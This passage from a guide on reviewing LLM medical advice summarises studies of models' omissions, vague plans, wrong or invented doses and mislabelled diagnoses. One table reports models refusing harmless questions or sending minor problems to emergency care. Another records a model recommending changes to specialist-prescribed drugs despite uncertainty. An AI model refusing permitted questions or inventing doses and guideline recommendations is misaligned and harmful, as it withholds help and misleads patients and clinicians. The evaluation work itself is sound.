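The easiest omission to check for is a finding in the patient's record that the answer fails to take into account. Before reading the answer, the reviewer goes through the record line by line and underlines each finding that should affect the plan. The reviewer then checks whether the answer reflects each underlined finding.

The answer has to act on the finding as well as mention it. Zhang and colleagues evaluated how models planned the tests needed before treatment. HealthGPT-Pro-4B, a small medical model, scored 93 out of 100 for picking out the relevant evidence, and GPT-5.1 scored 94. For the decisions themselves, the small model scored 37 and GPT-5.1 scored 97. Similarly, an answer that opens with "eGFR 30" and then prescribes nitrofurantoin mentions the patient's poor kidney function but doesn't account for it in choosing the drug.

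When a reviewer can't tell whether a finding affected the LLM's answer, the organisers can change only that finding and run the case again. If the LLM writes the same plan for a woman whether her eGFR is 30 or 90, it isn't using her kidney function. Jiang and colleagues say this kind of experiment is the way to learn whether the reasoning a model writes down produced its answer.

Models ignore findings more often when the record is long. Zhang and colleagues found the highest rate at follow-up after treatment, where the models failed to use 32% of the listed evidence. By then a patient's history covers many visits, and the researchers suspect that part of the difficulty is combining information from different dates. Reviewers in other fields look for other findings, such as the appearance of the tongue in traditional Chinese medicine.

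### Findings that the answer should have asked for

A missing question is harder to spot because the fact it would have uncovered is in neither the record nor the answer. To find one, the reviewer writes down the facts that would rule out each diagnosis and drug on the expected list, then crosses off those already in the record. The answer should have asked about the rest.

An answer can earn the credit with a question, a test order, or a condition on the treatment ("if she is not pregnant"). An unstated assumption that everything is normal earns no credit. If the answer includes a normal value that nobody measured, the reviewer should also record a hallucination.

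In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases and made them request each piece of information. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment planning. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, where some requested just one or two items and decided without seeing the genetic results that guide treatment. Models that obtained more of the information also scored better, with a correlation of 0.69 (1 would be a perfect match). That doesn't prove that asking for more would have raised the scores, since a better model may do both.

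*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to everyday practice. It turns 9,302 real emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital into an exercise in which the model starts with the patient's history and the notes made on arrival, then orders tests one at a time, each at a stated price. The study tested ten models on 400 of these visits. All ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results don't cover the leading commercial systems. The best model was right in only about half of the visits. In the 139 visits caused by a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta, the models missed between 24% and 45% of the diagnoses.

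The models often based a diagnosis on a single test value. Troponin is a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle, and emergency doctors repeat the test because the level can take hours to rise. When the models misdiagnosed a heart attack, they had looked at about one troponin result when three were available, and they took one normal result to mean that the heart wasn't the cause. They also diagnosed non-cardiac pain in some patients with known heart disease who had unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood and a heart attack may follow. After ruling out the heart, the models never ordered the CT scan that would have shown a clot in the lung or a tear in the aorta.

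Wu and colleagues then gave each model the whole record at once. In 45% of the failed cases, the same model failed again. A failure to ask for information can't explain those cases, because the model had the evidence and ignored or misread it. The other 55% look like failures to gather the right evidence. Any review with access to full records can repeat this test. If the mistake disappears when the LLM has the full record, the LLM had failed to ask for information it needed.

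Four emergency physicians in China worked through some of the same cases and missed 34% of the dangerous diagnoses, which is within the models' range. They read translated cases in unfamiliar software, so the result is weak evidence of how well they perform at work.

#### The guideline may not ask either

Reviewers often take their expected list straight from a guideline. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) show the weakness of this in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*. They studied intensive care patients in San Diego who were struggling to breathe and could have either high-flow oxygen through the nose or noninvasive ventilation, usually a tight mask through which a machine pushes air. A prediction model suggested one of the two, and the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the suggestion against two guidelines, corrected it if necessary and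 explained why.

Three intensive care physicians then reviewed the charts of 20 patients. The recommendation followed the guidelines in 19 cases (95%), but the physicians agreed with it overall in only 13 (65%). The explanation left out important information in six cases. The physicians judged that the errors in two cases could have led to severe harm or death.

The LLM had not recognised right-sided heart failure, vomiting blood and an altered mental state, which the reviewers named as possible reasons not to use noninvasive ventilation. A patient who vomits into a tight mask may inhale the vomit. Lu and colleagues had chosen not to emphasise these dangers in the prompt, because many of them have to be assessed at the bedside and don't appear in the record in time. They planned for the software to take the clinician through a list of them instead. This design is reasonable, but the recommendation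 on its own still doesn't include these checks, so the reviewers were right to mark it down.

The researchers picked the cases to be challenging, so six out of 20 is not an estimate of how often this happens. Not every disagreement was the LLM's fault, either. The three physicians individually agreed with it in 17, 14 and 15 cases, and in several patients either treatment was acceptable. But 19 of the 20 answers would have passed a checklist taken only from the guidelines. The people writing an expected list should therefore add a question about what in this patient's case would make a sensible doctor depart from the guideline.

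### Diagnoses, tests and follow-up that never appear

To find missing proposals, the reviewer compares the answer with the list three times, once each for the differential diagnosis, tests and follow-up. Separate passes help because a thorough differential can distract the reviewer from a missing instruction on when to come back. In the differential, the reviewer checks the dangerous conditions first. A condition should count in full only if the answer also follows up on it. For example, mentioning that pyelonephritis is possible is of little use without a question about fever.

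The study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much reviewers can miss if they look only for errors. Before treatment, when doctors arrange the tests that establish the diagnosis and prepare the patient, the models left out 33.4% of the expected decisions and got 0.3% wrong. They usually proposed a biopsy and scans but often left out hepatitis B screening, tests of organ function, and hearing and dental checks, even though treatment for this cancer can damage hearing and teeth. At follow-up, they left out 30.4% of the decisions and got 1.0% wrong.

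The pattern reversed when the models classified how far the cancer had spread. They got 48.2% of these decisions wrong and left out only 3.1%, so a reviewer of this step should focus on checking what the answer contains.

These rates are averages over 30 models, some of them small. GPT-5.1 left out only 1.9% of the decisions before treatment, so omissions this frequent aren't inevitable.

### Why 75% accuracy can go with 80% failure

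The best-known figures on missing diagnoses come from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The team gave 21 LLMs 29 written cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, the model first proposed a differential diagnosis, then chose tests, gave a final diagnosis and planned the treatment, receiving more information at each stage. The team ran every case three times and collected 16,254 responses.

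Every question had a list of options, several of which could be correct. Medical students matched each free-text answer to the options and compared it with the manual's answer key. An answer got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one.

Mass General Brigham announced in *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time and failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The paper itself is slightly more cautious, describing the differential failure rate as "often exceeding 0.80". It also reports overall accuracy between 81% and 90% for every model. The medical website Peter Attia MD puts accuracy on the differential alone at around 75%, which can't be the same measure as one the models fail 80% of the time.

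The two figures use different measures. Rao and colleagues define accuracy as the mean proportion correct, which allows partial credit, and the failure rate as the share of questions that the model did not answer fully correctly. Suppose the question about the woman with cystitis has six options, of which three belong on the list: cystitis, kidney infection and sexually transmitted infection. If an LLM selects only the first two, it has handled five of the six options correctly, or 83%, but its answer counts as a failure.

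Small errors add up quickly under a rule like that. If a model handles each of six options correctly 75% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18), a failure rate of 82%. At 95% per option, the failure rate is 26%. This is only an illustration, since the real questions have varying numbers of options and the errors are surely not independent, but the results are close to the published figures.

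| | Accuracy, with partial credit | Failure rate, no partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | about 75% | over 80% |
| Final diagnosis | over 90% | below 40% |

The paper's statistical model supports this reading. It puts accuracy on final diagnosis about 21 percentage points above accuracy on the differential. If accuracy were all-or-nothing, failure rates of over 80% on the differential and below 40% on final diagnosis would put the two more than 40 points apart, so accuracy must include partial credit. Adding 21 points to the 75% gives about 96% for final diagnosis, which is consistent with the hospital's "more than 90%".

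The hospital's announcement therefore almost certainly compared a lenient score for the final diagnosis with a strict score for the differential. The differential was the weakest part on either measure, but the gap is smaller than the difference between 90% and 20%.

The failure rate also doesn't measure omissions alone, because a list fails if it lacks a correct diagnosis or includes a wrong one. Marc Succi, who led the study, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Implications of AI Chatbots Performing Poorly at Differential Diagnosis* that the models failed in "getting the full list", which points to omissions. But in Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), he also worried about padded lists, and gave the example of a stroke patient who waits an extra hour while doctors work through diagnoses that should never have been there. Reviewers should count missing and wrong diagnoses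 separately, as recall and precision do.

The study probably underestimates the models a hospital would use now, because the researchers left optional reasoning modes and web search off and the newest models they tested date from 2025. But the cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training and scored higher as a result. A single student scored each answer, and no physicians took the same test. Succi told Medical Economics that the differential diagnosis was also by far the weakest part in the team's 2023 study, which used the same questions.

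Results are much better when the measure is whether the differential includes the correct diagnosis. According to the medical reference service epocrates, a 2026 study in *Science* found that the differential from OpenAI's o1 model contained the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 published cases and put it first in 52%. Rao and colleagues instead measured whether the whole list matched the answer key. A review of real advice needs both measures, because the doctor who receives the list doesn't yet know which diagnosis is correct, and a missing dangerous alternative matters even for patients who turn out not to have it.

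### How far clinicians agree on what is missing

Even with a good procedure, two experts will often disagree about whether an omission matters. The best evidence comes from *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which studied summaries of hospital stays, not diagnoses or treatment plans. Its tool, also called OmitEHR, learned from thousands of past admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would carry over into the summary. It ranks the sentences in a new patient's notes, and an LLM then checks which of the top 100 are missing from an AI-written summary.

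Two board-certified clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked gaps in each of 25 summaries, 250 in all. At least one of them confirmed 141 (56.4%) as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 71 (28.4%). Both rejected 109, and they split on the remaining 70. They agreed on 72% of the gaps, but given how often they confirmed gaps, they would have agreed on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.43.

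The clinicians disagreed mostly about importance. At least one clinician rejected 179 of the candidates, and the reasons included "clinically unimportant" for 146 of them and "already covered by the summary" for 66. Importance depends on what a later reader will need, and reasonable doctors judge that differently.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. The clinicians had never treated these patients, and the short LLM-written explanation beside each candidate may have swayed them. Lin and colleagues included no decoys, such as sentences that the summary did cover, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have confirmed a false alarm. The study also didn't measure how many omissions the tool missed, because that would have meant reading about 580 sentences per patient.

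Reviewers may agree more easily about a treatment plan than about a summary, because whether a patient's kidney function rules out a drug is less a matter of taste. But there is no good reason to expect disagreement to vanish. Organisers should settle which items are essential before scoring starts, add a few decoys, and publish both the number of omissions that every reviewer confirmed and the number that at least one did. In the OmitEHR study, the second number was twice the first.

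### Unstated items and poor records

Developers often object that the LLM knew about the missing item and merely didn't mention it. They are partly right. Zhang and colleagues asked about the same patients in three ways: with a broad request, a focused one, and a detailed one that worked as a checklist. All 30 models scored lower on decision quality with the broad request than with the focused one, by a median of 10.5 points out of 100. In one case, the plan from the broad request left out the biopsy, the search for distant spread and the routine blood tests, but the model included all three when the question was more focused.

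The checklist prompt recovered some of the omissions, with a median gain of 2.2 points, but answers from 28 of the 30 models became less faithful to the record. One answer to a detailed prompt about side effects stated an unconfirmed inflammation of the gullet as fact and recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing that it was still under way.

An omission can also be harmless if the reader already knows the missing item, as the Kenyan nurses presumably knew some of what the doctors' short replies left out. So the list of items the advice is expected to include should fit the person who will use it. A newly qualified doctor on a night shift might need to be told that a biopsy comes first, but a cancer specialist doesn't.

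For everything else, reviewers should score the answer as it stands, because that is what the clinician will read. The organisers can then ask the LLM one general follow-up question, such as "What else should I check in this patient?", and score the reply separately. The question mustn't name the missing item, because that would give it away. If the reply includes the item, a better prompt or template may fix the omission. Otherwise, the clinician will have to supply the item every time.

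The other objection is that the record was poor, which is often true. Most of the bedside dangers that Lu and colleagues describe were not in the chart. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could solve some of their chest-pain cases from the record, because the decisive evidence was in another hospital or in images that only the radiologist saw. Their exercise also had no results for tests the hospital team never ordered, so a model that requested a sensible extra troponin was told only that no result existed.

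A reviewer can sort the facts missing from an LLM's answer by whether they were available at the time. If a fact was in the record, the LLM failed to use it. If someone could have obtained it by asking the patient or ordering a test, the answer should have requested it, however poor the notes were. The reviewer should excuse an omission only if the fact emerged later or nobody could have obtained it at the time.

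Recording what each note lacked is still useful. If 15 of 20 cystitis notes contain no temperature, a different LLM won't fix that, and adding a temperature box to the form may prevent more missed kidney infections than changing the software.

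## Judging whether the advice is specific enough to act on

An answer can contain every item on the expected list and still be too vague to prescribe from. "Check her kidney function and choose a suitable antibiotic" covers both the eGFR and the treatment, but the doctor would have to look up everything that goes on the prescription. After looking for omissions, reviewers should therefore check whether a colleague could prescribe each medicine in the treatment plan using only what is written there.

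In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave this instruction to an LLM that checked patients' medicines in England's National Health Service: "Another clinician reading your intervention should know exactly what to do." This is a good definition of specific advice. "Stop diltiazem" (a heart drug) meets that standard, but "Review cardiac medications" doesn't.

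### A checklist for one medicine

A treatment recommendation needs up to nine details. The right-hand column gives them for the 34-year-old woman with cystitis.

| Detail | What the reviewer asks | Woman with cystitis |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Does the plan name one drug, or only a class such as "an antibiotic"? | Nitrofurantoin, slow-release |
| Dose | Does it give an amount and a unit, in a strength that exists? | 100 mg |
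| Route | By mouth, by injection, on the skin? | By mouth |
| Frequency | How often, and at what times if that matters? | Twice a day |
| Duration | How many days, or long term? | Three days |
| Kidney and liver function | Does the dose fit this patient's results, or does the plan ask for them? | Only if her eGFR is at least 45 |
| Compatibility | Does it fit her other medicines, allergies, illnesses and any pregnancy? | No allergy to it, and no antacid containing magnesium trisilicate, which reduces absorption |
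| Monitoring | What should someone check, when, and what result would change the plan? | Symptoms should improve within 48 hours |
| Stopping | When and how does the patient stop, and what should make her stop early? | After the last dose, or sooner, with medical advice, if she gets a rash or becomes breathless |

Some details don't apply to every patient. Blood tests would be pointless during a three-day course in a healthy woman, so the form needs a "not needed" box. Otherwise an answer padded with routine monitoring will score higher than a short one that is just as good. In traditional Chinese medicine, reviewers have to ask most of these questions about every herb in a formula.

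The words "in a strength that exists" are there because of a case in the NHS study. A woman was taking perindopril, a blood pressure drug, as one 2 mg tablet and one 4 mg tablet each morning. The LLM recommended replacing them with a single 6 mg tablet, which nobody makes.

### Rewriting a vague recommendation

Suppose a 68-year-old man has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and cause strokes. He takes ibuprofen for a painful knee and nothing to prevent clots. His creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly, is 135 micromoles per litre. An LLM recommends, "Consider anticoagulation and monitor renal function." This is correct, but it doesn't name a drug or dose, so nobody could write a prescription from it.

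1. Name the drug: "Start apixaban." The reviewer can now check it against the patient.
2. Add the dose, route and frequency: "Start apixaban 5 mg by mouth twice a day." This looks finished, and a hurried reviewer would stop here.
3. Adjust for the kidneys. Apixaban has a lower dose, 2.5 mg twice a day, for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: a creatinine of 133 or more, an age of 80 or over, and a weight of 60 kg or less. This man meets the first and not the second, and his note doesn't give his weight. So the plan becomes "Weigh him. Give 5 mg if he weighs more than 60 kg and 2.5 mg if he doesn't."
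4. Check compatibility. Ibuprofen and apixaban together make bleeding more likely: "Stop the ibuprofen and use paracetamol. Check his blood count, liver function and bleeding risk before the first dose."
5. Add monitoring: "Repeat the blood tests in six months."
6. Say how long and when to stop: "Continue long term. He should not stop without medical advice, and should get urgent help for heavy bleeding or a head injury."

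The finished plan is only a few sentences long. It depends on the patient's weight, which nobody has recorded, but it tells the doctor what to do in either case. Conditional advice like this is specific, and reviewers shouldn't mark it down as hedging.

Steps 3 and 4 come from errors that the clinician in the NHS study found. For a 68-year-old man with this creatinine, the LLM recommended reducing the apixaban dose based on his kidney function alone. For another patient with atrial fibrillation, it recommended starting apixaban without working out the risk of bleeding.

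### Why the advice comes out generic

A lack of medical knowledge seems to explain only a small part of why the advice is too general, at least in the better models. A model may be able to recite the three apixaban criteria and still not apply them to the man in the record. One plausible reason is that its training text contains the general rule many times and nothing about this man, so a sentence that suits anyone with atrial fibrillation is a likely continuation.

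*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify what goes wrong, using 2,756 cases from four online medical communities, two in English and two in Chinese, where verified physicians had replied. An LLM turned each physician's advice into about six criteria, and an automated grader scored 38 models against them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 39.2%. The scoring is harsh, because a sensible answer would lose marks if it differed from the physician's reply.

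The researchers then had another LLM, GPT-4.1, describe what had gone wrong in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of six models. They grouped the descriptions into seven types.

| Error type | What the model did | Range over six models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected context | Ignored details in the question, such as history or test results, and gave a template answer | 35–48% | 35% |
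| Overgeneralised guideline | Applied a sound rule too rigidly for this patient | 22–32% | 28% |
| Weak clinical reasoning | Failed to combine the findings into a diagnosis or plan | 7–36% | 13% |
| Misread question | Answered something else, or ignored an instruction | 0–12% | 0% |
| Knowledge gap | Gave wrong or outdated medical information | 0–17% | 8% |
| Excessive caution | Refused a harmless question, or sent a minor problem to the emergency department | 0–8% | 8% |
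| Hallucination or misclassification | Made up facts, or blocked a legitimate question | 0–6% | 0% |

A few cases fitted none of these types. For GPT-5.2, the first two types make up 63% of the total. In both, the medical facts may be right while the answer doesn't fit the patient.

These figures are approximate, because an LLM identified the faults and looked only at each model's worst cases. The shares for two of the models also add up to 123% and 133%, so some cases were probably counted twice. Rescaling those two columns to 100% narrows the range for neglected context to between 35% and 43%. Neglected context remains the most common type of fault for all six models, so the main finding still holds.

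Yan and colleagues also let the models look things up while answering new cases from January 2026. The weakest of the six, Qwen3-14B, improved from 8.7% to 15.5%, while the best, GPT-5.2, went from 36.8% to 37.2%. The researchers took the gains as a sign that failures on new cases come from gaps in knowledge. That explanation fits Qwen3-14B well, but GPT-5.2's small gain suggests that missing knowledge was not its main problem.

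### Medicine reviews in the NHS

The NHS study is better evidence because the patients were real and a clinician judged the answers. Normand and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the records of 277 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. The model had to list any problems with each patient's medicines and propose a specific fix.

Researchers looked into scoring the models' advice against patient records. When NHS staff review a patient's medicines, they enter a code for the result, such as a recommendation to stop a drug. These codes barely predicted whether medicines would change. Within three months, 30.8% of medicines had changed after reviews that found a problem, compared with 30.2% after reviews that recommended carrying on as before. The difference was no clearer over shorter or longer periods. The codes also leave out what the patient wanted and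 whether the patient was taking the tablets.

Established prescribing-safety rules, such as "no beta blocker for a patient with asthma", were a better guide. But for 22 of 73 patients whose prescriptions broke such a rule, the clinician, an expert in medication safety, didn't think the problem needed action. So the team relied on the clinician for every case.

The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. On the question "did it notice that something was wrong?", it made no misses at all. But it identified all the right problems and proposed a fully correct fix for only 71 of the 206, or 34%. The researchers sorted 178 failures by cause:

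| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acted despite uncertainty | 51 | Recommended withholding methotrexate, which a specialist had prescribed, without consulting the specialist |
| Applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Recommended restarting four heart medicines in a frail 80-year-old woman who had come off them nine months earlier |
| Misunderstood how care works in the UK | 30 | Called ramipril 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg a duplicate, although the patient needed both to reach 3.75 mg |
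| Got a fact wrong | 25 | Treated Monomil XL, an angina drug, as if it contained the blood thinner clopidogrel |
| Chose the right goal and an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Recommended stopping amitriptyline at once in a 76-year-old woman, when she needed to come off it gradually |

Only 14% of the failures were errors of fact. The model's instructions included some of the rules it broke. One was that doctors often combine tablets of different strengths to reach a dose, and another was that missing preventive medicines need no action in very frail patients or those with a short life expectancy. It still flagged the ramipril and recommended restarting the heart medicines. Lack of knowledge can't explain errors like these, because the rules were in the same input as the patient's details.

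A single clinician judged every case in the study while looking at the model's answer, which probably made agreement more likely. The records also had no free-text notes, so the model often couldn't tell why a patient was taking a drug. That excuses some of the 51 failures in the first row, but not all, because the model could still have recommended finding out the reason before changing the drug.

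### Antibiotic doses for pneumonia

If LLMs have trouble fitting a rule to a patient, more information about similar patients should help. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation*, built a system to provide this for people in hospital with pneumonia in Beijing. For each patient, the LLM received the admission note, seven measures of liver and kidney function, the antibiotics that five similar patients had received, extracts from guidelines, and rules written by clinicians. Two respiratory physicians decided the right prescription.

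The researchers scored the choice of drug alone, then the drug with its dose, frequency and route, all of which had to match. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect.

| | Drug only | Drug, dose, frequency and route |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone, first hospital | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 in the full system, first hospital | 0.81 | 0.75 |
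| DeepSeek-V3 alone, second hospital | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 in the full system, second hospital | 0.86 | 0.85 |

At the second hospital, the model alone lost a quarter of its score when dosing counted toward it, while the full system lost about 1%. The patients there had simpler prescriptions, which probably makes both versions look better than they are.

Removing the examples of similar patients lowered the dosing score at the first hospital the most, from 0.75 to 0.59. Removing the clinicians' rules lowered it to 0.65, and removing the guidelines lowered it to 0.71. It may be easier for a model to copy a dose from a comparable patient than to derive one from a rule. That is useful, but it also means the system could copy a hospital's bad dosing practices along with its good ones.

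Respiratory physicians then reviewed 45 of the system's errors. They judged 43 safe but suboptimal and two potentially unsafe. In both of the potentially unsafe cases, the system hadn't adequately accounted for liver or kidney function, although its input included the test results and rules for using them. The sample is small, so the true share of potentially unsafe errors could plausibly be as high as 15%. Still, a reviewer short of time should start with the kidney and liver row of the checklist.

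The high scores also cover only part of the checklist. Zhang and colleagues didn't score treatment length, what to monitor or when to stop, and the records had no reliable body weights, so nobody could judge weight-based doses.

### Too many steps

Some answers have the opposite fault and recommend far more than the patient needs. In *ClinicalMC*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on hospital stays in which the patient's condition changed over several rounds of treatment. They sorted 200 errors by hand into five types, one of which was a plan full of unnecessary tests and treatments. The other types were overlooking a small but important change, making a wrong diagnosis, reasoning badly, and errors that fit none of these.

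They scored treatment plans with the Jaccard coefficient, the overlap measure used in the breast cancer study. A plan with all five correct steps and 15 unnecessary ones would score 5 out of 20, or 25%. On the English cases, no model scored above 14% for the first treatment plan, while a medical student scored 83% on a sample. Some of that gap probably comes from reasonable alternatives that didn't match the reference plans. The reference plans for the first round of treatment are also open to question, because GPT-4o drafted them before people checked them.

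The results were very different when experts scored anonymised answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 9 out of 10 on the English cases. The experts scored comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, and all 21 models got the same safety score. Their form had no separate score for unnecessary steps, so its scores can't separate a good plan from the same plan with ten extra tests.

The choice of model matters too. In the pneumonia system, GPT-4o recommended 91% of the right antibiotics, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-V3. But 30% of GPT-4o's recommendations weren't in the reference prescription, while DeepSeek-V3's figure was 16%. An unneeded antibiotic can cause side effects and helps bacteria become resistant.

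Extra length is a smaller problem in the list of possible diagnoses. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored analyses of nine cases, some written by LLMs and some by doctors, on seven dimensions. Average scores were all around 3 out of 5, and the lowest was for how fully the analysis covered the possible diagnoses, so these physicians apparently wanted more there. Considering another diagnosis usually takes the doctor only a moment, whereas a test or a medicine burdens the patient, so reviewers should count needless tests and treatments separately from extra diagnoses.

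The same physicians tended to give lower marks for completeness of treatment when the case was in their own specialty, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071). If the difference is real, it would be a reason to have a specialist or pharmacist fill in the checklist, since a generalist may not notice that a plan lacks the usual monitoring.

### Invented doses

A model can also give specific numbers without evidence to support them. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 20 questions that patients ask about a bruised lung. Physicians found 44 faults in the 60 answers: 23 omissions, 11 hallucinations, six instances of outdated advice and four other errors. The hallucinations included unsupported drug doses, made-up data and guideline recommendations that don't exist.

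The researchers thought the hallucinations were riskier than the omissions, though there were half as many of them, because a patient may act on them. This seems right for doses in particular, since someone told to "take 800 mg every four hours" has less reason to check the packet than someone told to "take a painkiller". The chatbots were answering patients' questions, not writing prescriptions, and had web search and their longer reasoning modes switched off, so the study doesn't show how often a current system would invent a dose when answering a doctor.

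Reviewers have to check every dose against a formulary, a reference book of medicines and doses, because an invented dose looks the same as a real one even to a careful reader. They should mark any dose they can't find. Normand and colleagues suggest that software could check each product's contents in the same way, which would have caught the error about Monomil XL.

### When a vague answer is safer

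A vague answer is often safer than a precise wrong one, because the prescriber can see that something is missing and will look it up. A wrong dose that looks complete may go straight onto the prescription. Whether vague answers are safer overall depends on how often the system gets the dose wrong, how many of those errors the prescriber catches, and how often prescribers make mistakes when they look up the dose themselves.

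Suppose a system gives exact doses for 100 patients and gets ten wrong. If the prescribers catch seven, three wrong doses get through. If the system named only the drugs, the prescribers would have to look up all 100 doses and might get two wrong. On these invented figures, the vague system is slightly safer. If the precise system made only five errors and the prescribers still caught 70% of them, one or two would get through. It would then be at least as safe as the vague system and would save 100 searches.

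Vague advice is unsafe when the reader can't supply the missing detail, as with a patient at home, or has no time to, as in an emergency. It is also dangerous when people will get the missing detail wrong. For example, patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. A plan that gives the drug and the dose but leaves out "once a week" is worse than one that doesn't mention methotrexate.

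Pushing a model to be specific has risks. Normand and colleagues told theirs to propose decisive action so that it wouldn't answer everything with advice to see a doctor, and they acknowledge that this may have made it overconfident. The clinician rated only one of the 178 failures as potentially severe. In that case, the model recommended immediately stopping verapamil, a heart drug, in a 76-year-old woman with heart failure. Verapamil is a bad choice in heart failure, but she also had atrial fibrillation and was probably taking it to control her heart rate. One of the example answers in the instructions began "Stop verapamil immediately". One case can't prove that the example caused the error, but such instructions should include an example in which the right answer is to get more information before acting.

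A better answer for her would have been "Verapamil is unsafe with her heart failure. Phone her cardiologist today to agree a replacement that controls her heart rate." The doctor would know what to do next, even without a dose.

### Scoring detail and correctness separately

In the short model form, the specificity row measures how much detail a plan contains. It needs a partner that measures whether the details are right. For each of the nine items on the checklist, the reviewer marks whether the plan states it and, if so, whether it is correct for this patient. Here is how that works for the man with atrial fibrillation, assuming that he weighs 80 kg:

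| Plan | Details stated | Stated details that are right |
|---|---|---|
| "Consider anticoagulation and monitor renal function" | 0 of 9 | None to check |
| "Apixaban 2.5 mg by mouth twice a day, long term" | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| The finished plan | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

A single total would rank the second plan higher, because it has four correct details and the first has none. But the second plan gives half the dose he needs, which leaves him less protected against a stroke, and that error matters more than the four correct details. Giving half credit for the right drug at the wrong dose would cause the same problem. The organisers should publish both columns and list every wrong dose individually, however good the rest of the plan is.

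The last two items on the form are the number of tests and treatments that the patient doesn't need and the number of figures that the reviewer couldn't find in any reference. For every fault they recorded, the physicians in the lung study wrote down a reason and the guideline or standard practice behind it. This takes longer, but it lets someone else check whether a dose was wrong or only different from what the reviewer would have prescribed.

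## Checking the terminology

A plan can cover every expected item, with the right doses, and still harm a patient because one term is wrong. Clinicians choose treatment based on terms such as the name of a disease, the stage of a cancer or the abbreviation next to a drug. If "pyelonephritis" goes into the record of the 34-year-old woman with cystitis, the next doctor to open it may prescribe a longer course of a different antibiotic for a kidney infection she doesn't have.

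The name of a condition also influences how patients respond to it. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a review article, describes seven studies in which people read about the same condition under different names. Names that sounded more medical or more serious generally made the condition seem worse, raised anxiety or made people want treatment more. *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, which covers two randomised experiments on low-risk prostate findings, concludes that changing the label would probably reduce overtreatment. All these studies used hypothetical scenarios, so real patients may react differently.

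Terminology faults fall into four kinds, and each has a harmless lookalike.

| Fault | Example | What could change | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong term | Stage M0 (no distant spread) for a cancer that has spread | Surgeons may plan to cure it with an operation alone | An old name for the same disease |
| Term too broad | "Urinary infection" for a woman with fever and pain in her side | She may get a bladder drug for a kidney infection | "Heart attack", without the artery, in advice on giving up smoking |
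| Term from another medical system | "Prevent liver fibrosis" as the treatment principle in a traditional Chinese medicine plan | The practitioner can't choose herbs from it | An ultrasound result next to the Chinese diagnosis |
| Misread abbreviation | "n3", a pack size, rewritten as "three times a day" | The patient may take the wrong dose | "BP" left as it is in a note to a doctor |

### Wrong terms

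Doctors describe most cancers with a TNM stage: T for the tumour itself, N for nearby lymph nodes and M for distant spread. According to *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a lung cancer study, treatment planning is based on the stage, but imaging reports rarely state it. Someone therefore has to work it out from the radiologist's description, and LLMs have become good at this. *Evaluating large language models for automated TNM staging from PET-CT reports* found that ChatGPT 5 staged six kinds of cancer more accurately than junior radiologists did.

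The remaining errors differ in importance. In *LLM-powered TNM staging of neuroendocrine tumors from PET/CT reports*, the older ChatGPT-4o labelled T2 tumours as T3 nine times and confused M1 (distant spread) with M0 twice. Its score for M was still 0.99 out of 1. The two M errors matter more than the nine T errors because distant spread usually changes the aim of treatment. For a T error, the reviewer has to check whether the guideline's recommendations differ between the two T categories.

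*An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (Matheson, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) examines how LLMs handle ambiguous records. Two Claude models answered questions for an American heart registry from the unedited records of 25 patients. Accuracy was 96% on questions such as whether a patient had received a drug, and 62% on questions about when something happened, though there were only four of those. The models were right about diabetes and high blood pressure every time, but about a history of heart attack only 68% of the time. One plausible reason is that heart patients' notes also mention heart attacks that doctors suspected, ruled out or were treating that day.

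The models were instructed to decline when unsure, but they declined only 43 times out of 4,214. Two trained staff agreed on about 98% of the answers, so most questions had an answer that a careful reader could find. Reviewers should therefore credit a plan that flags an unclear diagnosis, because models seem to pick one by default.

### Terms that are too broad

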